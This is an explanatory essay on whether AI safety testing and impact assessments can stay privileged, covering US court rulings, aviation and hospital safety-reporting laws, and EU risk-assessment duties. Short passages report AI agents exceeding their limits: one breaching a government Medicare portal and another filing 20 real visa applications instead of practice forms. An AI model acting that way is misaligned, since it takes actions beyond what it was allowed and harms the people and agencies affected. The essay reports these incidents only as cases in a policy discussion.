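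In June 2020, Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld a magistrate's order that Capital One hand over Mandiant's report in *In re Capital One*. He ruled only on work-product protection, not on attorney-client privilege. To qualify, the report had to have been written when litigation was a real likelihood, and Mandiant must not have been likely to write much the same report without that prospect. The bank easily met the first requirement but failed the second, because its old and new agreements with Mandiant covered identical services. It had also paid Mandiant at first from a fund for "business critical" expenses, and had later relabelled payments from its cybersecurity budget as legal costs. Trenga treated the report's wide circulation as further evidence that the bank needed it for business. He did not decide whether sharing it would have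 forfeited protection.

Capital One pointed out that it also had a second report, written by its own security staff. Trenga called that report "relatively short and somewhat conclusory" and saw no sign that it resembled what Mandiant would have written without the lawyers. An AI company should therefore not expect Target's result if its engineers run only a cursory test while the thorough one is done for its lawyers.

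Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* cites decisions from other courts that protect an investigation if preparing for litigation was a key reason for it, even if there were other reasons. The same investigation could therefore be protected in one court but not another, and a company can't be sure in advance where someone will sue.

### Three tests of a hiring tool

Suppose the voice-cloning company from the earlier examples builds an automated interviewer that phones job applicants and scores their answers. The company plans three tests before selling the product.

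| Test | Reason for testing | Is the report likely to stay private? |
|---|---|---|
| Do applicants with foreign accents get lower scores for the same answers? | Outside lawyers need the result to advise on discrimination law | Probably, if few people see it |
| Could a fraudster use the interviewer to collect applicants' bank details? | The company wants to find misuse before launch | Probably not, because a careful company would run this test anyway |
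| Does the interviewer meet the accuracy standard in a new state law? | The law requires a yearly test and a report to the regulator | Very unlikely, although a lawyer's separate advice about the result would be private |

The comparison with the breach cases is weaker than law firms' advice suggests. Target and Capital One were facing lawsuits when their investigators started work. A company testing a new product usually isn't, so work-product protection will rarely apply, and even the accent test would depend on attorney-client privilege alone.

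The company would have trouble claiming privilege over the test that the state law requires. Documents prepared to meet regulatory requirements are not work product, according to the law firm Traub Lieberman's account of the Capital One case. Sending the report to a regulator would also undermine any claim that it was confidential legal advice. This could change if the law itself protected such reports, as some aviation and hospital laws do.

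Privilege would not protect the underlying facts. If the accent test found that applicants with strong accents scored 12 points lower on average, a rejected applicant who sued could not get the lawyers' report, but could ask the lead engineer under oath whether accents affect scores. According to Eichen and colleagues, the other side can ask employees about such facts even if the employees learned them only from a privileged report. The applicant's own expert could also test the product. The lawyers' opinion on whether a 12-point gap is illegal would stay private unless a judge applied the crime-fraud exception, as one did in Meta's case.

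In practice, secrecy protects the company more than this rule suggests. The applicant has to think to ask about accents, and an engineer who never saw the report can honestly say he doesn't know.

The company also can't keep a test secret and then use its best results in court. For example, the music publishers suing Anthropic over copyright tested its chatbot, Claude, for evidence. As Cox explains, the court in December 2025 treated prompts that reflected the lawyers' thinking as work product. But the publishers planned to have witnesses testify about the tests, so they had to hand over the failed attempts as well. The court said that a party supplying "the numerator" must let the other side see "the denominator". According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026), the order did not cover the lawyers' own prompts or the investigation before the lawsuit.

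An AI developer could face the same choice. If it tells a jury that its safeguards held in 950 of 1,000 attacks, it should expect to produce the records of the 50 that succeeded. A safety test is often a company's best evidence that it took reasonable care, but the company can't use that evidence if it keeps the test privileged.

### Drafting risk documents with a chatbot

Employees can also lose privilege through the software they write with. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, knew he was under investigation when he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, and in February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

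Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, refused privilege for Heppner's exchanges with Claude for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and disclose them to others, including regulators. Third, he had not used Claude to get legal advice, though Rakoff considered this a closer question. The work-product doctrine did not protect the documents either, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Sending them to the lawyers afterwards did not protect them.

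Rakoff applied the ordinary rules of privilege and did not rule that using AI always forfeits it. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) criticises commentators who say he did. Rakoff also suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner had used Claude on his lawyers' instructions.

Other courts have been more protective. On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff disclose her work with ChatGPT. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes the judge's reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one does not reveal anything to an opponent. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* describes a third case, *Morgan v. V2X*, that reached the same result. Both decisions concern work product, so they would give little protection to a risk form written without a lawsuit in mind.

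The Heppner ruling changes little for an engineer who uses a chatbot to fill in an ordinary impact assessment, because the form would be open to discovery even if the engineer had written it without one. But the chatbot may keep a record of how the wording changed. The finished form might mention "some potential for fraud", while the chat log shows the engineer typing "anyone with a stolen card can do this" and asking for something milder. Cox advises companies to expect requests for prompts, outputs and logs.

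The ruling matters more for an employee who has seen privileged advice. If a product manager pastes the lawyers' memo about the accent test into a consumer chatbot, the company could lose protection for the memo. Rakoff wrote that Heppner had waived privilege over any of his lawyers' advice that he typed into Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* lists "internal assessments of risk" among the material people should be wary of entering.

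A business account with strict confidentiality terms would reduce this danger. ComplexDiscovery's *Defensible by Design* (2026), which reports on a panel sponsored by a legal technology vendor, recommends getting the provider's written promise not to train on the company's data. But such an account does not make a conversation with a chatbot privileged. Rakoff held that the absence of a lawyer was enough to defeat Heppner's claim.

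### Whether secrecy makes products safer

The best argument for privileged testing is that some companies would otherwise not test, or would test without writing much down. Eichen and colleagues point out that good red teaming produces extensive records, which gives companies a reason to avoid doing it. Testers can also be blunt when they don't expect a jury to read their notes, and "It marks down Nigerian accents" is more useful to a manager than "potential variance across speaker groups".

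Privilege could change the decision in the earlier invented example, where the company preferred not to look because a written record would have forced it to buy even the $5 million fix. Suppose privilege keeps the record from the jury. If the fix costs $1 million, the company still buys it, for a total expected cost of $1.5 million. If the fix costs $5 million, the company ignores the risk and expects to pay $2.0 million. Looking therefore costs $1.75 million on average, compared with $2.0 million for not looking.

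Privilege would therefore lead this company to test for the danger and to fix it if the fix was cheap. It would also let the company ignore a danger that was expensive to fix, with less fear of a jury. The company would benefit little, since a test costing more than $250,000 a year would cancel the gain, and outside lawyers are expensive.

The main objection is that steps to strengthen a claim of privilege also keep findings away from people who could use them. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) drew on interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, 69 in all according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their direct contact with the client and restricted who could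 see their conclusions. Lawyers increasingly asked for no final report. One investigator recalled reporting to a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

Lawyers also insisted on hiring investigators who did not know the client's systems well. Capital One had warned that the order against it would encourage this. Trenga replied that companies could protect such work by using a different vendor, team or scope of work. An investigator who has never seen a network will probably take longer to understand it, though the advice may be legally sound. The interviews don't measure how many later breaches resulted from these practices.

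The same secrecy could do more damage in AI, where engineers need the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard. DLA Piper reports that small changes to a product, such as replacing the model that writes its summaries, can weaken safeguards engineers thought they had left alone. Engineers would want to repeat the old attacks after every change, but they can't if the attacks are in a law firm's files. Eichen and colleagues would let staff who are fixing a legal risk see the findings, but want to keep that group as small as possible.

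They also say it is safest to disclose little or nothing from the testing to regulators or the public, because releasing part of it may forfeit protection for the rest. A company might defend that secrecy for a hiring tool, but if a test showed that a model could help someone make a weapon, the government and other developers might need the details quickly.

Starting from a legal question can also narrow what gets tested. DLA Piper's lawyers choose what to test by asking which laws apply to a product. For the voice-cloning software, that approach would probably find fraud and privacy violations, but it could easily miss the false warnings that set off a bank run. Privilege suits a specific question about discrimination law much better than a broad search for misuse. Courts are less likely to protect the broad search, and its results are the ones engineers most need to see.

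Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the records of a breach investigation whether or not a lawyer is involved. In exchange, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* similarly urges Congress to create a new privilege for investigations after a breach. Under either proposal, a company would have less reason to withhold the findings from its engineers.

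## Aviation and hospital laws that protect safety reports

Laws have protected safety reports in aviation and medicine for decades, whether or not a lawyer commissioned them. American pilots can avoid a penalty by reporting their own mistakes, and hospitals can study how they injured a patient without having to give the study to the patient's lawyer.

### Reporting to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a Virginia hillside, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the US reporting system to the lack of information sharing that a 1974 crash investigation revealed.

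The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, created the programme in 1975. It asked the space agency NASA to run it, because people would report more freely to an agency that could promise them anonymity. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event or hazard on a form, online or by post. Organisations can also forward reports from their internal systems.
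2. NASA staff look for crimes and accidents. They send those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For every other report, they time-stamp the strip that identifies the sender and return it as a receipt, keeping no copy. They also delete details that could identify anyone else.
4. They pass urgent hazards to the FAA and publish regular findings.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports, and a regulation bars the FAA from using them to punish anyone. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality while NASA has managed it.

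Pilots can also use the receipt to avoid a penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days. This waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence do not qualify. According to AOPA, pilots often file reports to get this waiver.

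The waiver covers FAA penalties but not lawsuits. This limits its value as a model for AI companies, whose lawyers worry at least as much about juries as about regulators.

### Patient safety work product

Hospitals had the same worry. Doctors used to hesitate to document mistakes because a patient's lawyer could use the document in court, according to *Court decides*, an article by the American Medical Association, which lobbies for doctors. Congress responded in 2005 with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act.

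Under the Act, a hospital can send reports to a patient safety organisation, which studies errors and advises its members on preventing them. A report or analysis becomes privileged "patient safety work product" if the hospital prepares it for that organisation, sends it, and it could improve care. The organisation's own analyses are also privileged. Patients' lawyers can still obtain medical charts, bills and other original records, as well as anything the hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting system. A judge can release protected material for a criminal case in narrow circumstances.

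A patient who fell during a stay at a Kentucky hospital sued and asked for the hospital's incident reports. The hospital withheld one incident report and a root cause analysis, a structured study of why the fall happened. In December 2025 the Supreme Court of Kentucky protected the analysis. Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis* explains that the hospital had prepared it for a patient safety organisation and sent it there. The incident report was not protected because hospitals must produce such reports anyway, according to CaseMine's commentary on *Baptist Healthcare System v. Kitchen*.

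Other courts have ruled differently. In 2020 a Pennsylvania appeal court refused to protect a hospital's root cause analysis. Carlton Fields' *Pennsylvania Court Sets Out New Work Product Privilege Considerations* reads the ruling as a warning that a suitable document is not enough by itself to secure protection. An Illinois court ordered a hospital to disclose the report that had started its safety process. Henry's *Court should respect privilege tied to Quality Related Event report* reports that doctors' representatives called that decision misguided.

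A federal appeals court gave the privilege its broadest reading in *In re Baycare Medical Group*. Tara Loux, a doctor, had sued her former employers for discrimination and wanted their quality files. The trial judge ordered the employers to produce them, reasoning that the privilege covers only documents made solely for safety reporting. The appeals court rejected that test in May 2024. Katten's *11th circuit rejects sole purpose argument* quotes the court's reasoning that a hospital may use protected material internally for any purpose, including discipline. A hospital could therefore rely on a file when evaluating a doctor and still withhold it from her.

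### More reports, and perhaps more safety

People report more when they expect no punishment. ASRS has received over two million reports, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). Denmark allows a closer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, and also confidential and free of punishment. Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, counted 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Incidents cannot have become 65 times as common in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously not have reported. Because the duty to report and the protections began together, the figures don't separate their effects.

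Showing that protection prevents accidents is much harder. Flying has become far safer since 1975, but airliners also gained ground-collision warnings, better engines and better simulators. Wei and Heim credit ASRS with providing hazard information that was unavailable elsewhere. That information could plausibly have reduced crashes, but this does not establish how many it prevented.

The evidence on the hospital law is similar. In a 2019 survey by the US health department's inspector general, more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent further incidents. The 80% figure reflects hospitals' opinions of a service they had chosen to use, and the survey did not measure injuries.

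Protection does not guarantee more reports. The US railway regulator modeled a reporting system on ASRS and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. The clearest measured benefit in Wei and Heim's review comes from mandatory reporting. Kesari (2023), which they cite, found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%.

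### Why judges refused a general privilege

Companies have asked judges to recognise a privilege like the hospital one without a statute. They rely on *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice suit over a patient's death in Washington. The plaintiff sought the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed the patient's care. The judge refused, reasoning that doctors would stop criticising one another constructively if their remarks could be used in a malpractice trial, though he allowed disclosure in cases of exceptional necessity. Lawyers extended this reasoning to argue for a broader "self-critical analysis" privilege that would cover any organisation's candid review of its own conduct.

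Most federal courts have declined to adopt it. Federal Rule of Evidence 501 lets judges create new privileges, but they rarely do because each one deprives a court of relevant evidence. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to protect the confidential reviews that universities use in tenure decisions. The university argued, as in *Bredice*, that disclosure would make reviewers less frank. The justices doubted that the effect would be so large, and noted that Congress had not created such a privilege when it had the chance.

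The ruling most relevant to AI is *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), in which an injured seaman sought the minutes of a ship's safety committee. A federal appeals court held that no such privilege covers routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. It reasoned that companies have strong reasons to conduct those reviews anyway, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions. An AI impact assessment is a routine review before an accident, so a company would have great difficulty claiming the privilege for one.

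The court may have been too optimistic about those motives, since fear of lawsuits can also stop a company from looking for problems. But judges deciding one dispute at a time are badly placed to write conditions that limit what a privilege covers, such as the Act's requirement that a hospital send its analysis to an outside organisation.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives repairs a narrower protection. A plaintiff can't use a safety measure that a company took after an injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. Without the rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that jurors would treat it as an admission of fault. The plaintiff can still mention the repair for other reasons, such as to show that it was feasible if the company disputes this. The rule limits what a jury hears, so the plaintiff's lawyers can usually still obtain the documents. Most courts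 apply the rule only to the repair, not to the investigation that led to it.

Suppose the voice-cloning company's pharmacy line reads out 15 mg and a patient hears 50. The table compares Rule 407 with an imaginary AI law modelled on the hospital Act.

| Evidence | AI law modelled on the hospital Act | Rule 407 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the call | Open, as an original record | Open |
| Engineers' study of the error | Private, if they wrote it for a safety organisation and sent it there | Usually open |
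| Forecast, written before launch, that patients could mishear doses | Possibly private, on the same conditions | Open |
| Update that reads each digit separately | Open | Not usable to prove fault |

### Protected incident reports for AI

AI companies keep few formal incident records that outsiders can learn from. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, had hoped companies would contribute their own cases. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he blames the lack of contributions on fear of liability. Many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling them harms or incidents, which recalls General Motors' word list.

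Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI agents that break out of their limits. They report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared early findings before finishing its own investigation. Its explanation concerned timing rather than lawsuits, so a liability shield might not have led it to report sooner.

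The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would require developers to report incidents and give them some protection when they do. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises bills, materials created only to prepare a report could not be used as evidence against the developer that sent it. Developers that broke the law could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

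Much depends on the word "only", which resembles the sole-purpose test that the appeals court rejected for hospitals. If engineers write a study to fix the product and then attach it to their report, they did not create it only for the report, and a plaintiff could probably still use it. The bill would therefore protect the covering letter better than the analysis that makes the product safer. But if the protection were broader, a company could hide ordinary engineering work by sending a copy to the government.

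Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June 2026, and two Democrats joined as cosponsors in August. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan, and PolicyRisk lists no votes on it. A separate House bill, H.R. 9333, would set up a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for reporting AI flaws, according to a summary by the House Science Committee Republicans. Either bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

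The White House has moved faster on security. In October its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A memo dated 7 December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*). The memo itself does not give AI developers immunity for recording how their products could hurt people.

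### The RISE Act

Other proposals would protect a company from the lawsuit itself but leave its documents open. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls this approach the carrot, meaning immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The best-known example is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025.

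The bill covers errors by AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use in serving clients. To earn immunity, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card describes the product's training data, testing, limits and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, and the developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. The developer must also tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes.

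The developer must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure mode. If it misses the deadline and the omission causes a later injury, it loses immunity for that product. The immunity never covers recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

This rewards candour and, unlike secrecy, gets the warning to the doctor who needs it. It does less to make a company look for danger, because the bill requires disclosure of "known" failure modes, and a developer that never tested for one has nothing to disclose. The developer's model card must describe testing at least as rigorously as competitors' cards do, but this helps only if the competitors are thorough.

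Immunity also weakens a company's reason to fix the problems it finds. In the earlier invented example, a developer with full immunity would owe no compensation whether or not it made the cheap fix. It might still pay for the fix, because customers could refuse a product with an alarming model card or a court could call inaction reckless. The injured client might be able to sue only the professional.

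The bill offers almost nothing for catastrophic misuse. If a fraudster cloned a bank chief's voice, the developer would get no immunity for that harm, because the fraudster is not a professional serving a client. The developer would therefore have no new reason to write about it.

The RISE Act was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026, after its intended effective date of 1 December 2025, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*. Some legislators were instead considering stricter rules for AI developers. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a duty to design AI products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks", according to Rozen's (2026) *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch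 Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Witnesses and forecasters

Some AI incidents are near misses like those pilots report, events that could have caused harm but didn't. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model, told to complete a practice copy of a government form, found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The government processed none of them. Other developers could learn from this incident, as TWA's pilots could have learned from United's.

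ASRS is a poor fit for impact assessments because they mostly contain forecasts. A pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude has made a mistake at a known time, so the FAA can set a ten-day reporting deadline and waive one penalty. A prediction of fraud has no equivalent date, and a company could list every harm it can think of in the hope of being protected against all of them. ASRS also excludes deliberate violations, and the same rule would exclude a company that foresees a serious danger and launches anyway.

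Anonymity would also be hard to preserve. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of many thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a useful description of a failure would often identify the developer. Wei and Heim add that AI companies compete over the technical details they would need to share, and that the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

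The hospital Act is a closer match because it was designed with lawsuits in mind and covers analyses that could improve safety, whether or not anyone has been hurt. But hospitals can send their analyses to established organisations that know how to study them. AI would need a similar body, with enough expertise to question a developer's forecast and enough independence to warn others of the danger.

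### What victims lose

The strongest argument against these laws is that they deny evidence to injured people who already know less than the company does. A root cause analysis may be the only document that explains an accident in plain terms, and the hospital can read it while preparing its defence.

Supporters reply that the facts stay available. The Kentucky patient could not get the analysis, but she could get the incident report and her medical records, and her lawyers could question the staff. Legal Theory Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026) summarises a proposal for AI companies to separate facts from analysis in the same way. Software would generate factual records automatically, and incidents that met preset criteria would pass to lawyers for a confidential investigation. Engineers would still receive the safety findings as product requirements. Celone and colleagues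 also want a law shielding companies from liability connected with reporting incidents.

Such a separation works well for the misheard dose, because the recording survives and the patient's expert can listen to it, but less well for a forecast, which has no event to record. Test results can stay open, but the company's prediction that someone would be hurt is itself a fact that the family in a negligence case may need to prove. If a law hid that prediction, the family would have to use outside evidence to show that a careful company should have seen the danger, and there may be very little such evidence for an unreleased model or an unfamiliar kind of attack.

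## Europe's compulsory risk assessments

The American aviation and hospital laws protect people who report, but mostly keep reporting voluntary. The European Union (EU) requires the largest technology companies to assess their risks, and can fine them for doing it badly. Social media platforms and search engines have had this duty since 2023. Their record gives some idea of what to expect from AI developers, whose duties began in 2025.

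### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess four groups of "systemic risk":

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and free expression;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health and to minors, including their physical and mental wellbeing.

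Companies must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. An outside auditor checks their compliance each year, and the companies publish both the assessment and the audit. They may cut confidential material from the public version if they send regulators the full one. The first assessments and audits appeared in late 2024 (Scott 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*).

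The law covers foreseeable harms as well as existing ones. But the European Board for Digital Services, which brings national regulators together, limited its first report on systemic risks to harms that had already happened. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises this limit for weakening a law that was meant to be forward-looking.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law studied three rounds of assessments and found five major gaps. Its *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), published by EDRi, concludes that the documents are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency in their current form. Audits did not always catch what the assessments missed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that in the first round, neither TikTok's assessment nor its audit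 examined whether the app's time limits for minors worked.

### Comparing the assessments with internal documents

The lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media gave researchers a rare chance to check such assessments against what the companies knew. In *Measuring Risk*, a study for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) compared the 2025 assessments of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram with internal documents that US courts had released. They also used reports by expert witnesses, who had access to confidential company files, but left out depositions. For each safeguard described in an assessment, they looked for internal figures on whether people used it and whether it worked.

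The clearest example is TikTok, which presented its screen-time tools in its assessment as a way for users to manage their time but said little about results. One of the few numbers it published was the count of EU users who had filtered out certain hashtags or keywords (2,619,937), which doesn't show whether the filters protected anyone.

TikTok's internal figures were far more informative. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77% to 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which TikTok switched on by default. Only about 1.5% used screen-time breaks, and 0.7% to 1.8% used sleep reminders. In another internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos telling them to take a break.

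TikTok's managers had also limited how much the tools could achieve. The head of research and development wrote that the company could accept a 5% drop in the time that minors and "excessive users" spent on the app. A tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on it, and a 5% cut from 242 minutes is about 12 minutes. Product staff tracked the tools against this limit, and one employee warned that the company could lose advertising revenue if these users spent less time on the app.

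Meta had similar figures about parental supervision. It told Europe that parents could use its Family Center to supervise their children's accounts, but did not report how many did. An expert for the plaintiffs cited Meta's statement that 0.38% of young US Instagram users were enrolled in supervision in March 2025. The plaintiffs blamed the low enrollment on Meta's design, which required parents and teenagers to go through several steps to opt in.

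In the third example, Meta acknowledged in its assessments that Instagram's account recommendations could "connect bad actors to minors" and said it used "specialized tooling" to identify suspicious accounts, but it did not say how large the danger was. According to the plaintiffs, Meta's internal statistics showed that over three months in 2023 the feature recommended adults who were grooming children to nearly two million minors, and that 22% of the recommendations led to a follow request. Chapman and Steinberg calculate that minors sent nearly half a million such requests, but this assumes that each minor received one recommendation and that minors sent all the requests.

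Meta's assessments barely addressed the risk that notifications keep people on apps too long, although TikTok's assessment discussed it. An internal Instagram presentation reported that a third of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with a notification. Meta had studied the risk, so a better method for finding risks would not have filled this gap.

### How far to trust the comparison

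Most of the internal evidence comes from the plaintiffs' court filings and experts, who had strong reason to choose the most damaging documents. The defendants objected that they had not yet had a full chance to offer other evidence or interpretations. Meta has since argued its case before juries, with poor results, but neither company appears to have responded to the study.

The figures also describe mostly American users, while the assessments concern Europeans. Many of the figures are undated or older than the safeguards in the 2025 assessments. A few are hard to reconcile. For example, two of the study's figures can't both be true of the same group at the same time: nearly 9 million American minors used TikTok for more than 3.5 hours a day, and 10 million users, "presumably" American minors, used it for more than six hours.

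The researchers were also limited to the published assessments. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for the largest platforms, may have received fuller versions. Whether or not it did, the Commission criticised TikTok's risk assessment and safeguards in February 2026, when it preliminarily found that the platform's addictive design broke the law.

These weaknesses affect individual numbers more than the main finding that both companies measured how their safeguards performed but left most of the results out of their public assessments. The institute has since extended the comparison to Snap and YouTube. It also compared their assessments with Knight-Georgetown Institute researchers' reading of court documents.

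Litigation may partly explain the omissions. American plaintiffs were suing both companies while they wrote their European risk assessments, and an admission that 0.38% of young users had parental supervision would have helped the plaintiffs in court. The DSA requires effective safeguards but doesn't specify which figures companies must publish as proof.

### What the AI Act asks of model makers

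The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the experts who drafted the detailed rules. They expected the duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

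CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four duties that Article 55 gives these companies. The companies must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The article contains little detail on how to do any of this.

The details are in a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a procedure that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market. Every company that signs the chapter must assess four risks:

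- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks carried out with the model's help;
- harmful manipulation, such as using the model to deceive large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Besides these four, the company must list other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents and damage to democratic processes as examples. When making the list, the company must consider research, similar models, past incidents, near misses and warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model makers. The company then examines the nature and source of each risk to decide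 which are systemic.

Unlike the ISO definition of foreseeable misuse, the Code therefore makes a developer consider terrorists and hackers.

### From a scenario to a Model Report

An invented example shows what the remaining steps require. A developer is preparing a new model and has reached the entry for cyberattacks.

1. **Write scenarios.** The developer describes how the harm could happen. In one scenario, a small criminal gang uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and locks the records of 200 hospitals.
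2. **Test and estimate.** It tests whether the model can find and exploit such flaws, including with open-ended tests meant to reveal abilities nobody expected. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, for example a 1% to 3% chance each year of a loss of €1 billion to €5 billion.
3. **Set limits.** It defines measurable levels of ability and explains which risks it would accept at each level. One level might be that the model can break into a well-defended test network without human help. The developer must leave a safety margin, because testers may underestimate a model and attackers may get around its safeguards.
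4. **Decide.** If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment.
5. **Report.** It sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office before release.

In the Model Report, the developer must list its safeguards and describe the limits of each. It must also explain in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. Finally, it must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities.

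The AI Office also gets evidence to check these statements. The report includes all test results relevant to the risks and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company that follows the rule can't pick only the exchanges in which its model behaved well. The company also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators.

Risk estimation is the weakest step. The Code allows a company to describe a risk as "moderate", or to use a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. The earlier bank-run example showed that such a matrix can rank a rare catastrophe below a routine refund. A regulator can question a range of probabilities and losses, but it's difficult to show that "moderate" is wrong. The number and detail of the scenarios also need only be "appropriate", so a reluctant company could include few scenarios and describe them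 in little detail.

### Who signed, and what stays confidential

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code did not exempt it from Article 55. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the same duties, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance. The practical benefit of signing is that the company and the regulator have already agreed on what a satisfactory assessment contains.

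The public will see much less of these assessments than of the platforms'. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep what companies send it confidential. LexBlog notes that signatories publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports, and only "as necessary". Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full report might explain how to defeat a safeguard that stops a model from answering questions about weapons.

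This confidentiality binds the European authorities but probably does not protect the developer's own copy in an American lawsuit. Privilege would not protect it either, because the developer writes the report for a regulator. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but an American judge would not have to exclude the report from evidence.

A developer therefore still has a reason to describe its risks mildly. But doing so is now risky, because the Commission can fine a company that answers its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

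### Enforcement since August 2026

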